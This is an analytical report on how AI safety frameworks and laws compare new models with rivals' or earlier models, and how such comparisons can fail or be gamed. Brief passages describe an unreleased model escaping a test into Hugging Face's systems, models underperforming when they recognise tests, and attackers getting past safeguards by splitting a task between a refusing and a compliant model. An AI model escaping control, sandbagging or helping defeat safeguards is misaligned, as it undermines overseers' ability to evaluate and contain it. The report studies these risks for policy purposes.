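| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, unless that competitor has a safeguard worth copying. In that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The commitments also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it often won't have. When the evidence is poor, the company must use its judgement, so the commitment to delay may not apply when outsiders would most want it to.

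### OpenAI's framework under revision

OpenAI is also replacing its framework, but for a different reason. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds that OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

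OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds in September. Its *Path to Astra* classified the company's model Astra as the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The classification was based on Astra's own capabilities, so the strength of rivals' models didn't affect it. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

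Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's protections for each stage of development: containment during research, testing and monitoring during use by staff, and safeguards against misuse and misaligned behaviour after release.

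OpenAI appears not to have published a successor to the 2025 framework yet, so the 2021 baseline and the clause on weaker rivals are still its published rules, although both may soon change. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a much lower threshold for harm. It covers any risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

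### Europe's safe reference model

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to developers whose models have "systemic risk", a term it ties to "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The reference is post-AI, but it has the opposite effect to Meta's, because a model that equals the best ones available faces stricter rules instead of being excused. As the best models improve, a model can in principle drop out of the category without becoming less dangerous.

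The Act combines this moving reference with a fixed number. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter warned that hundreds of models could exceed this number within a few years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and wanted the Commission to keep the rules focused on risks specific to the frontier.

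The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta, among the voluntary code's signatories.

Under the Code, a company has to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, using tiers that it defines and justifies itself. A comparison with another model doesn't replace this step for a new frontier model. It can, however, reduce the outside scrutiny of a model that is no more dangerous than one already accepted. Appendix 2 of the chapter sets the conditions, which a company has to check separately for each systemic risk. A model can serve as a "safe reference model" if

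1. it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or has gone through the full process of assessment and mitigation, with the company judging its risks acceptable and sending a report to the EU's AI Office;
2. the company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards; and
3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

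The Code assumes a company knows enough about its own models. A rival's closed model would rarely meet the second condition, since outsiders can't inspect it. The rule is therefore much narrower than the companies' clauses about competitors, which depend on judgements about models the company may know only from public information.

The exception for older models is more lenient. A model from early 2025 can qualify as a reference model without having gone through the Code's process, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. Without some such exception, companies would have had no reference models when the Code began. But under this exception, a lack of known problems substitutes for an assessment.

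A new model is "similarly safe or safer" than the reference if

1. the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
2. the new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk; and
3. the company knows of no difference between the models that would increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is higher.

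The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for what it doesn't know about the reference. Suppose the reference solves 60% of the problems on a benchmark, the new model solves 59%, and each score could be off by 3 points. The new model could easily be more capable than the reference, so its lower score is not enough by itself. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin.

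If a model meets the conditions, the company does not need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release. It also does not have to give such evaluators free access afterwards to help monitor the model. It still has to identify and analyse the risk itself and justify the exemption in its report to the AI Office.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance because new evidence shows it is more dangerous than the company thought. The company then has six months to find another reference that the newer model matches, or to complete the parts of the process it had skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during those six months, so the public could be depending on a comparison that the company knows is out of date.

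Most new flagship models don't qualify for the exemption, because companies build them to score higher than their predecessors. The exemption is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model, where repeating every outside test would probably reveal little if the original assessment was sound.

Under a separate security exemption, a company doesn't have to apply the Code's protections against theft if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Williams and colleagues note that the Code therefore allows comparison with an open competitor for security, but they find it less clear whether it does so for other safeguards.

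The Code's opening principles also require companies, in many cases, to adopt at least the "state of the art" in managing risk, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. If one company finds a better way to test models for dangerous abilities, others may have to adopt it. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguards is similar but weaker.

### Fifty casualties, and information from elsewhere

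California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) starts from a fixed amount of harm. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits certain crimes or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

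Unlike a maximum death rate for a nuclear plant, these figures limit the size of the harm but not its probability, so they don't set an absolute limit on risk. A one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths and a one-in-ten chance involve the same amount of harm, and only the words "foreseeable and material" distinguish them.

The law then adds a comparison by excluding risks from information that a model provides if the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can cite a textbook or a website, but not a rival's chatbot. This sets a pre-AI baseline without having to choose a year, such as 2021 or 2023, but the baseline will become harder to apply as AI systems write more of the web.

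The exclusion also requires the information to be public in a "substantially similar form". Each step of a dangerous procedure might be in some published paper, while no paper combines the steps or explains what to do when one fails. A model that does both provides something the public sources don't, so the exclusion probably wouldn't cover it. By contrast, OpenAI's lowest tier for weapons includes models that combine public information within a field and even some that give step-by-step guidance.

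SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk determines what the framework must cover, but doesn't prohibit releasing a model above a certain level of risk. Developers set their own capability thresholds.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that the model caused or "materially enabled". If another person inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the developer could have foreseen and reasonably prevented what that person did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the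 bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that modelled it more closely on California's law.

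## Is a model harmless if something equally capable is already available?

California's SB 53 doesn't let a developer excuse a dangerous answer by arguing that a rival's chatbot would have given it too. But when deciding what to release, some developers similarly argue that withholding or guarding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already use an equally capable one.

The argument is strongest for attackers who can freely choose between models. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be an attacker's chance of success with each available model, after getting past whatever safeguards it has. An attacker who picks the most useful model succeeds with probability

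max(q₁, q₂, q₃, …)

A new model raises an attacker's chance of success only if it is more useful to the attacker than every other available model. If a rival's unguarded model already gives a 28% chance, a new model that gives 28% or less adds no risk. Safeguards on the new model would then prevent no harm, but would still block some legitimate requests. If the rival has published its model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, so the new model's developer gains nothing by delaying its release.

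By 2026, attackers could often get a model nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working independently and cost about half as much to run. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can now run such models in secret, while defenders can't access Anthropic's more advanced Mythos.

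### Six steps for judging an open model

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a step-by-step method. Some researchers were then warning that open models could provide accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while others pointed out that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought such disputes persisted because the two sides were answering different questions. They therefore adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps and tried them on two kinds of misuse.

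| Step | Finding flaws in software to attack | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop, and a bot that made over 100,000 such images |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can remove the images |
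| Evidence of marginal risk | No known successful use of open models | Vast numbers of images, and several documented incidents |
| Ease of new defences | AI also helps defenders find flaws | The models can run on a phone, so restricting them is hard |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

They judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws and considerable for the images. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but it took skill. Once someone has adapted an open model to depict a particular person, non-experts can use it much more easily than Photoshop. So an existing tool that can produce the same result isn't equivalent if far fewer people can use it.

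The verdict on software flaws was based only on evidence available in February 2024. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues) reported that Z.ai's next model could build complete attacks on software flaws without human help. This doesn't count against the six steps, because the last one requires the analyst to state what could make the verdict out of date.

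Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They stressed that these six studies hadn't established a marginal risk but weren't necessarily wrong. They didn't offer the steps as a complete basis for release decisions, because the steps don't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

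In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, partly because of such comparisons. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, and could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

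They then retrained the model themselves, using OpenAI's most effective methods. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while general ability stayed about the same. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to do well in hacking competitions.

In biology, they compared the retrained model with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that didn't refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The last row of the table gives the average for four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

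| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
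| SecureBio's tests | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

In cybersecurity, o3 was the only reference, and no version of gpt-oss beat it. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Retraining raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level competition problems slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of them. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example while searching public code for flaws, but would probably be noticed doing so against a live system.

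Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion depends on comparing gpt-oss with both o3 and existing open models. OpenAI had classified o3 as below its "High" threshold, so a model generally weaker than o3 should also be below it. But OpenAI can monitor people who use o3 and cut them off, so an open model as good as o3 could still give attackers something new. The comparison with open models addresses this, because attackers could already download those. But that comparison alone wouldn't be very reassuring if the existing open models were dangerous. In cybersecurity, only the comparison with o3 supports the conclusion.

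The comparison with open models was also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is an error on the cautious side. Other errors could make it look less dangerous. The tests were mostly harmless stand-ins, some results were noisy, and the scores didn't measure how easy each model was to run or retrain.

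Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI based its decision on a baseline that keeps changing and on its own rules, without external oversight. SecureBio's tests provide some independent evidence, but OpenAI still decided which comparisons mattered and how large a lead was acceptable. Transformer adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable evaluations.

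### Two releases in 2026

The AI company Thinking Machines used the same reasoning for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that neither was among the most capable models, so it mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, retrained the models to look for worst-case abilities and had four outside organisations test Inkling. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add such risk.

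The company called such a finding "important but not sufficient" and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. Inkling can process images and sound, and customers can easily customise it. Two models with the same test scores can differ in these ways, as the Photoshop example shows.

Several existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, also supplied data for the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). An open release can therefore help other developers build a similar model, as well as give them a reference that makes their own model look less risky. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing decisions about openness on demonstrated safety and the context of release rather than on precedent.

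Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is a harder case because it matched a capability that already existed but that attackers could not easily use. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and given it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious users could do.

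Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. The availability argument requires a reference model that attackers can use, not merely one that exists. Safeguards can also be worthwhile even if a rival makes them obsolete within months, because defenders can use their head start to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen report that the company also added systems to screen risky requests. According to them, Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. This argument is about benefits, so it could justify a release even if the marginal risk is substantial. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help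 defenders.

In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which bases the scrutiny a model gets on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them gets standard tests, and one well below them gets lighter checks. However, the framework uses closed models as the reference even if their developers restrict or guard them well. An open copy of Mythos Preview would therefore have counted as equal to the best closed models and received only standard tests.

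### What a company needs to know about its rival

Williams and colleagues examine the argument in the form that matters most for closed models, where a company wants to weaken its own safeguards because a rival's are weaker. To do this without raising total risk, the company needs to establish that

- the rival's model has crossed the same capability threshold,
- the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and
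- weaker safeguards on its own model would not meaningfully increase the total risk from all models.

Companies find it hard to determine even their own models' abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't yet determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A rival's published results may be incomplete or exaggerated, or may come from tests that aren't comparable. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because a rival may keep some of them secret and others may not show in the model's behaviour. A company under commercial pressure is likely to overestimate the rival's model and underestimate its safeguards, because those errors are convenient.

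These difficulties are smaller when the rival's weights are public. Fasano and colleagues could test GLM-5.3's abilities and safeguards themselves. With a closed rival, a company can't test as thoroughly unless the rival cooperates, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a joint exercise in 2025.

### Will attackers switch?

The third condition depends on what attackers would do. An attacker who doesn't know about the rival's model can't switch to it. People may use a well-known model even if a less famous one would help them more, so the companies with the best-known models have the least reason to assume their safeguards make no difference. In the invented example, the new model failed the comparison once half of the novices would otherwise have gone without AI.

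Switching can also be difficult. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But one skilled group can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. If they do, switching will be easy for criminals who use such markets, though perhaps not for a lone attacker with no contacts.

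The formula at the start of this section assumes that each attacker uses only one model, even if every attacker knows about both and can switch freely. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested what happens when attackers use two. The task was to produce working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus wrote good code but refused to add the hole, while weaker open models were willing but often couldn't write the code. The attacker therefore asked Claude for ordinary, secure code and had a weaker model add the hole.

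| Weaker model | Best result alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |

The results cover 300 combinations of a programming task and a security hole. Another model, GPT-4, judged whether each attempt had worked, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a rise from 3.3% to 42.7% is too large to be mainly due to grading errors.

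Adding up the marginal risks of models combined like this overstates the total risk. Adding Claude raises the success rate by 39.4 points if Llama 2 is already available, and adding Llama 2 raises it by 42.7 points if Claude is already available. Together that makes 82.1 points, almost twice the total risk. With two equally capable models that do the same job, the sum is too low, because each appears to add nothing when the other would have sufficed.

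Williams and colleagues cite this experiment as a reason to think a second risky model may add risk. It supports them only indirectly, because Jones and colleagues combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that didn't. When a company weakens its safeguards to match an equally capable rival, the result is two capable models that both comply. Such a pair is more dangerous than either model alone only if the two have different strengths. Claude's tendency to refuse harmful requests also didn't prevent this kind of misuse, since each request it received was harmless by itself.

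### Accidents and loss of control

Some harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, don't involve an attacker looking for the most dangerous model. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation in a million, and people have a billion conversations with it each year. That makes 1,000 cases a year. If another company uses the same weak safeguards on an equally popular chatbot, there will be about 1,000 more, because its customers would not otherwise have been using the first chatbot. Williams and colleagues list encouraging delusions and helping with suicide as other harms that grow with the number of people exposed.

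The risk of losing control can grow with the number of models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and another has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model therefore adds almost as much risk as it would if the first didn't exist. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models could exchange code or strategies, which would raise the total risk above this estimate.

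### The third developer

The result is different when disaster is already likely. Suppose that each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The first one to appear decides the outcome, because it prevents any later one from taking over, and 90% of first ones are fatal to humanity. With n developers, the risk is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

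since 0.2ⁿ is the chance that none of them succeeds in building one. The table compares this with a case in which each developer independently causes a catastrophe with a probability of 1%.

| Developers | Risk in the superintelligence example | Added by the last developer | Risk at 1% each | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 1% | 1 point |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
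| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 2.97% | 0.98 points |

In the superintelligence example, the third developer adds under 3 percentage points of risk, which is 4% of what it would have added alone. In the safer world, that share is 98%. The excuse that others would cause the disaster anyway is therefore strongest where the total danger is greatest.

The figure of 2.88 points is still useful to a developer deciding whether to quit. If it quits and the other two carry on unchanged, the risk falls only to 86.4%. If quitting would mean giving up valuable safety work, the developer could reasonably decide against it. But each of the three can make the same calculation, whichever of them started first. Their separate contributions add up to 8.64 points, whereas the risk would fall by 89.28 points if all three stopped. So the calculation may excuse a developer for not quitting alone, but it doesn't excuse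 refusing an agreement that all three stop.

The calculation also assumes that a new developer doesn't affect the others. If competition from a third developer makes everyone hurry, and the share of first superintelligences that are fatal rises from 90% to 95%, the total risk is 94.24%, and the third developer has added almost 8 percentage points. But developers use similar technology and may all fail at the same obstacles, in which case an additional developer changes the chance of a superintelligence even less than the table shows.

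Some developers reply that it is better to have them at the frontier because they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose the third developer in the example is as likely as the other two to be first, but has a 50% chance of making its superintelligence safe instead of 10%. The total risk is then 76%, about 10 points lower than with two developers. To avoid raising the risk, it needs a chance of about 19%, nearly double its rivals'. The reply is therefore coherent, but the fact that rivals would build the technology anyway is not enough to support it. The developer must also actually be much safer than they are, and must not speed them up.

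### Five asbestos mines

Courts have to deal with harm that several parties could each have caused. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who worked at five asbestos mines and developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Exposure at any two of the mines would have been enough to cause it. Each company can truthfully say that if it had protected the worker, the other four would still have caused the disease. Under a strict but-for test, none of them would be liable.

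Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable, because the law drops the but-for test in some cases with several contributors. Philosophers discuss the same problem using the example of two shooters who fire at the same victim. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims if several models contributed to one person's injury, for example by producing intimate images of them. They also point out that a company that recognised a risk and guarded against it, then weakened its safeguards to match a rival, would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They present this as a possible danger for companies, not as a full legal analysis.

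The analogy is imperfect, because all five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, whereas an attacker may use only one of several available models. The developer of that model would have to argue that the attacker could have used another, even though the other played no part in the attack. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's objection to a similar defence in copyright law seems to apply here too. The availability of a rival's model is much more relevant to forecasting how much harm a release will add than to deciding who should pay when a particular model has been used to hurt someone.

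### A race to weaker safeguards

Comparing models with their rivals also lets the least careful company influence the standard for all the others. Suppose four equally popular companies have safeguards that stop 99%, 99%, 99% and 80% of dangerous requests. If attackers are spread evenly and don't switch, 5.75% of their requests succeed. If the three careful companies then lower their safeguards to 81%, just above the weakest one, the figure rises to 19.25%. If all the attackers had already moved to the weakest company, 20% of requests would have succeeded both before and after the change. Each careful company may believe that the attackers have already moved when they are actually still spread evenly.

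Companies can reply that safeguards take time and money, and Williams and colleagues accept that it seems reasonable to ask why a company should pay for protection that doesn't make the world noticeably safer. They answer that a good safety record can bring commercial benefits, such as customers' trust and readiness for later regulation. But these benefits may not outweigh the cost in a close race, so Williams and colleagues think a downward spiral is plausible unless a government intervenes.

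OpenAI's answer is to require itself to stay more protective than the rival whose conduct it cites. This rule prevents OpenAI from becoming the weakest company, and the requirement to announce any change gives critics a chance to object. But the rule ties OpenAI's minimum to a rival's decisions. If the weakest company in the example later drops from 80% to 60%, OpenAI needs only 61% to stay ahead of it. Only OpenAI's condition about overall risk could then prevent a further cut, and OpenAI would have to know how many attackers switch to apply that condition.

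## How can a comparison be gamed, and do small increases add up?

A less safe rival can raise the level of risk a developer may accept, but so can the way risk is measured and compared. A developer can pass a relative test by making its model safer, but also by raising the measured risk of the reference, lowering the measured risk of its own model, or expressing the margin in a more convenient way. Some of these happen without any intention to cheat, and outsiders often can't tell whether they were deliberate.

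### Passing without being safe

If a rule lets a developer compare a new model with any earlier one whose risk it has judged acceptable, the developer has a reason to choose the most dangerous model the rule allows. In the invented example of the dangerous task, the new model would pass a comparison with the developer's last model but fail one with any safer model.

US rules for medical devices allow a similar choice. Under the 510(k) procedure, a company may sell a device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which regulators call the predicate. The company proposes the predicate, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can disagree. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the choice of predicate determines what safety and effectiveness information the company needs. *The landscape of artificial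 intelligence-enabled medical devices* describes three AI products for intensive care whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image. These examples show how much freedom companies have, but not that the companies chose these predicates for being easy to match.

A developer that runs a trial with people can shrink the measured uplift by giving the control arm better tools. In the same example, the new model raises novices' success rate by 18 points compared with the tools of 2023. If novices in the control arm can also consult an expert, and 26% of them succeed, the model adds only 4 points. No developer is known to have chosen a control arm to hide uplift.

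Control participants who secretly use the model have a similar effect. In medicine, *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other arm's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

Unequal elicitation can also hide a difference. For example, a reference model might solve 28% of a set of hacking problems with 100 attempts at each, while the new model solves 24% with ten attempts at each. The new model would look weaker even if it could solve 36% with 100 attempts. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were unequal in the opposite direction, because OpenAI retrained its own model but not the other open models. The new model's behaviour can also hide a difference. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A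 model that underperforms when it recognises a test may score below an older model that doesn't recognise one.

If a test is so easy that both models score 99%, or so hard that both score zero, the measured difference is tiny whatever the real one is. Medical researchers say that a trial with this flaw lacks "assay sensitivity". *Through the looking glass* explains that this is a particular problem in trials that aim to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. An insensitive test can make the new drug pass such a trial, whereas it would make the drug fail an ordinary one. AI testing has already had this problem, apparently by accident. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints, so those results couldn't show which model was more dangerous.

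The European Medicines Agency suggests adding a placebo arm where possible, to check that the trial can detect a drug that works. A placebo arm is often unethical when an effective treatment exists. AI evaluators could run a similar check more easily by adding a model they know is much weaker and discarding any test on which it does as well as the others.

If each model is compared only with the last one, a developer can pass the test by splitting a large advance into several releases. A jump in novices' success rate from 25% to 37% would exceed a 5-point limit on increases. But the developer could release versions with rates of 29%, 33% and 37%, and each would pass against the one before. No developer is known to have done this deliberately, and intent would be hard to prove because companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to release improvements gradually.

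The final method is to switch between differences and ratios. Suppose researchers expect 10% of patients on an existing heart treatment to have a serious complication, and allow the new treatment 5 percentage points more. The limit is then 15%, or 1.5 times the expected rate. If only 4% of patients on the existing treatment have the complication, the same margin allows 9% on the new one, more than double.

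*Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* shows that this matters in practice. About three-quarters of the trials it examined used a difference as the margin. When the researchers recalculated those margins, almost a quarter of the analyses gave a different result. Ten analyses that originally found the new treatment acceptable no longer did so, and none included a warning about this possibility. An unexpectedly low complication rate is enough to cause the problem, so these changes don't imply cheating. But an AI developer that chose the measure after seeing its results could make increases look small by describing a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% as "one point" and a rise from 40% to 55% as "a ratio of under 1.4".

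### How small increases add up

Risk can grow a great deal even if every developer tests honestly. In the table's scenario, each release is allowed up to 5% more risk than the last, and developers use the whole allowance every time.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |
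| 30 | 5% | 332% |

If each release increases risk by the full 5% allowed over the previous model, the risk more than doubles after fifteen releases (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), even though every model passes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to such exponential growth. A margin in percentage points produces linear growth instead. At 5 points per release, novices' success rate at a dangerous task would rise from 30% to 60% in six releases.

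If the reference is the most dangerous model on the market, each company's increase also raises the starting point for the others. Five companies would then need only three releases each to complete the fifteen steps. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" when several models each add a little risk and none crosses a threshold alone, but the total grows substantially. Williams and colleagues call it the "boiling frog" effect.

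Setting the margin at zero doesn't fully solve the problem, because tests are imprecise. If a test can't reliably detect a difference of less than 3 points, a model that is 2 points more dangerous than its predecessor will often pass, and ten such models in a row would add 20 points.

Risk that grows slowly is also easy to overlook. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a nuclear conflict or a biological outbreak gives people a definite event to imagine, while a risk that builds up over many separate decisions may not. For example, an institution that repeatedly relies on similar AI recommendations could reinforce the same bias across many cases. Ziosi and colleagues worry that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected across the industry while the individual comparisons create a false sense of safety.

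These warnings are based on arithmetic and on how the rules work. Nobody has yet measured risk creep in AI, but medicine has used similar comparisons for decades, and its record offers some evidence of how often they lead to decline.

### Drugs that replace other drugs

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If the new treatment passes, it may become the reference for the next trial. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, drug A cures 60% of patients, and a placebo cures 30%. If each new drug cures 8 points fewer than the last, every drug is within the margin, but the fourth new drug cures only 28%, which is worse than the placebo.

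Researchers call this process "biocreep". *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses drugs that prevent migraine, explains that biocreep can go unnoticed because a trial that compares only B with A doesn't check whether A still works as well as it did in its original trials against a placebo.

The evidence for actual decline is weak. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the FDA's use of these trials in *New Drug Approval* (2010). It found no evidence of biocreep, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO issues report on non inferiority studies* (2010). Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* says the GAO also found the new drugs more effective than a placebo. This is only partly reassuring, because a drug could provide half the benefit of its predecessors and still beat a placebo.

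Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, examined registered trials from 2000 to 2007 and obtained results for 63 of the 74 that had finished. On average, the new treatments did better than the ones they were meant to match. Beryl and Vach concluded that a general decline was not imminent, although some individual treatments could still be worse.

A later study by the same team, Gladstone and Vach's *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), tested whether the usual margins would prevent a decline if new treatments did tend to be worse. They took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times under each of three assumptions about how many new treatments are less effective than the existing ones.

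| Scenario | Less effective among all new treatments | Less effective among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% | 36% |
| Moderate | 69% | 52% |
| Pessimistic | 84% | 68% |

The trials filtered out some inferior treatments in every scenario. But in the moderate scenario, which Gladstone and Vach considered the most interesting, more than half of the treatments that passed were less effective than the ones they might replace. Only about two-fifths of the trials had margins strict enough to bring that share below half. The margins would therefore offer limited protection if new treatments tended to be worse, which the study doesn't show. The team's earlier data fit the optimistic scenario better.

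Drugs may have held up partly because companies try to make them more effective. The statistical rules also help. A trial usually has to show that the new drug is within the margin even after allowing for chance, so a drug exactly at the limit has only a 2.5% chance of passing. The chance that four such drugs pass in a row is about one in 2.5 million. If an AI developer only checks whether the measured difference is within the margin, a model exactly at the limit passes about half the time.

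The drug industry's record is weak evidence that AI will avoid the same problem. Successive AI models are likely to become more dangerous as they become more capable, whereas successive drugs don't tend to become more dangerous as they become more effective. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many useful abilities, such as those that help to discover drugs, are closely related to ones that could help someone build a weapon.

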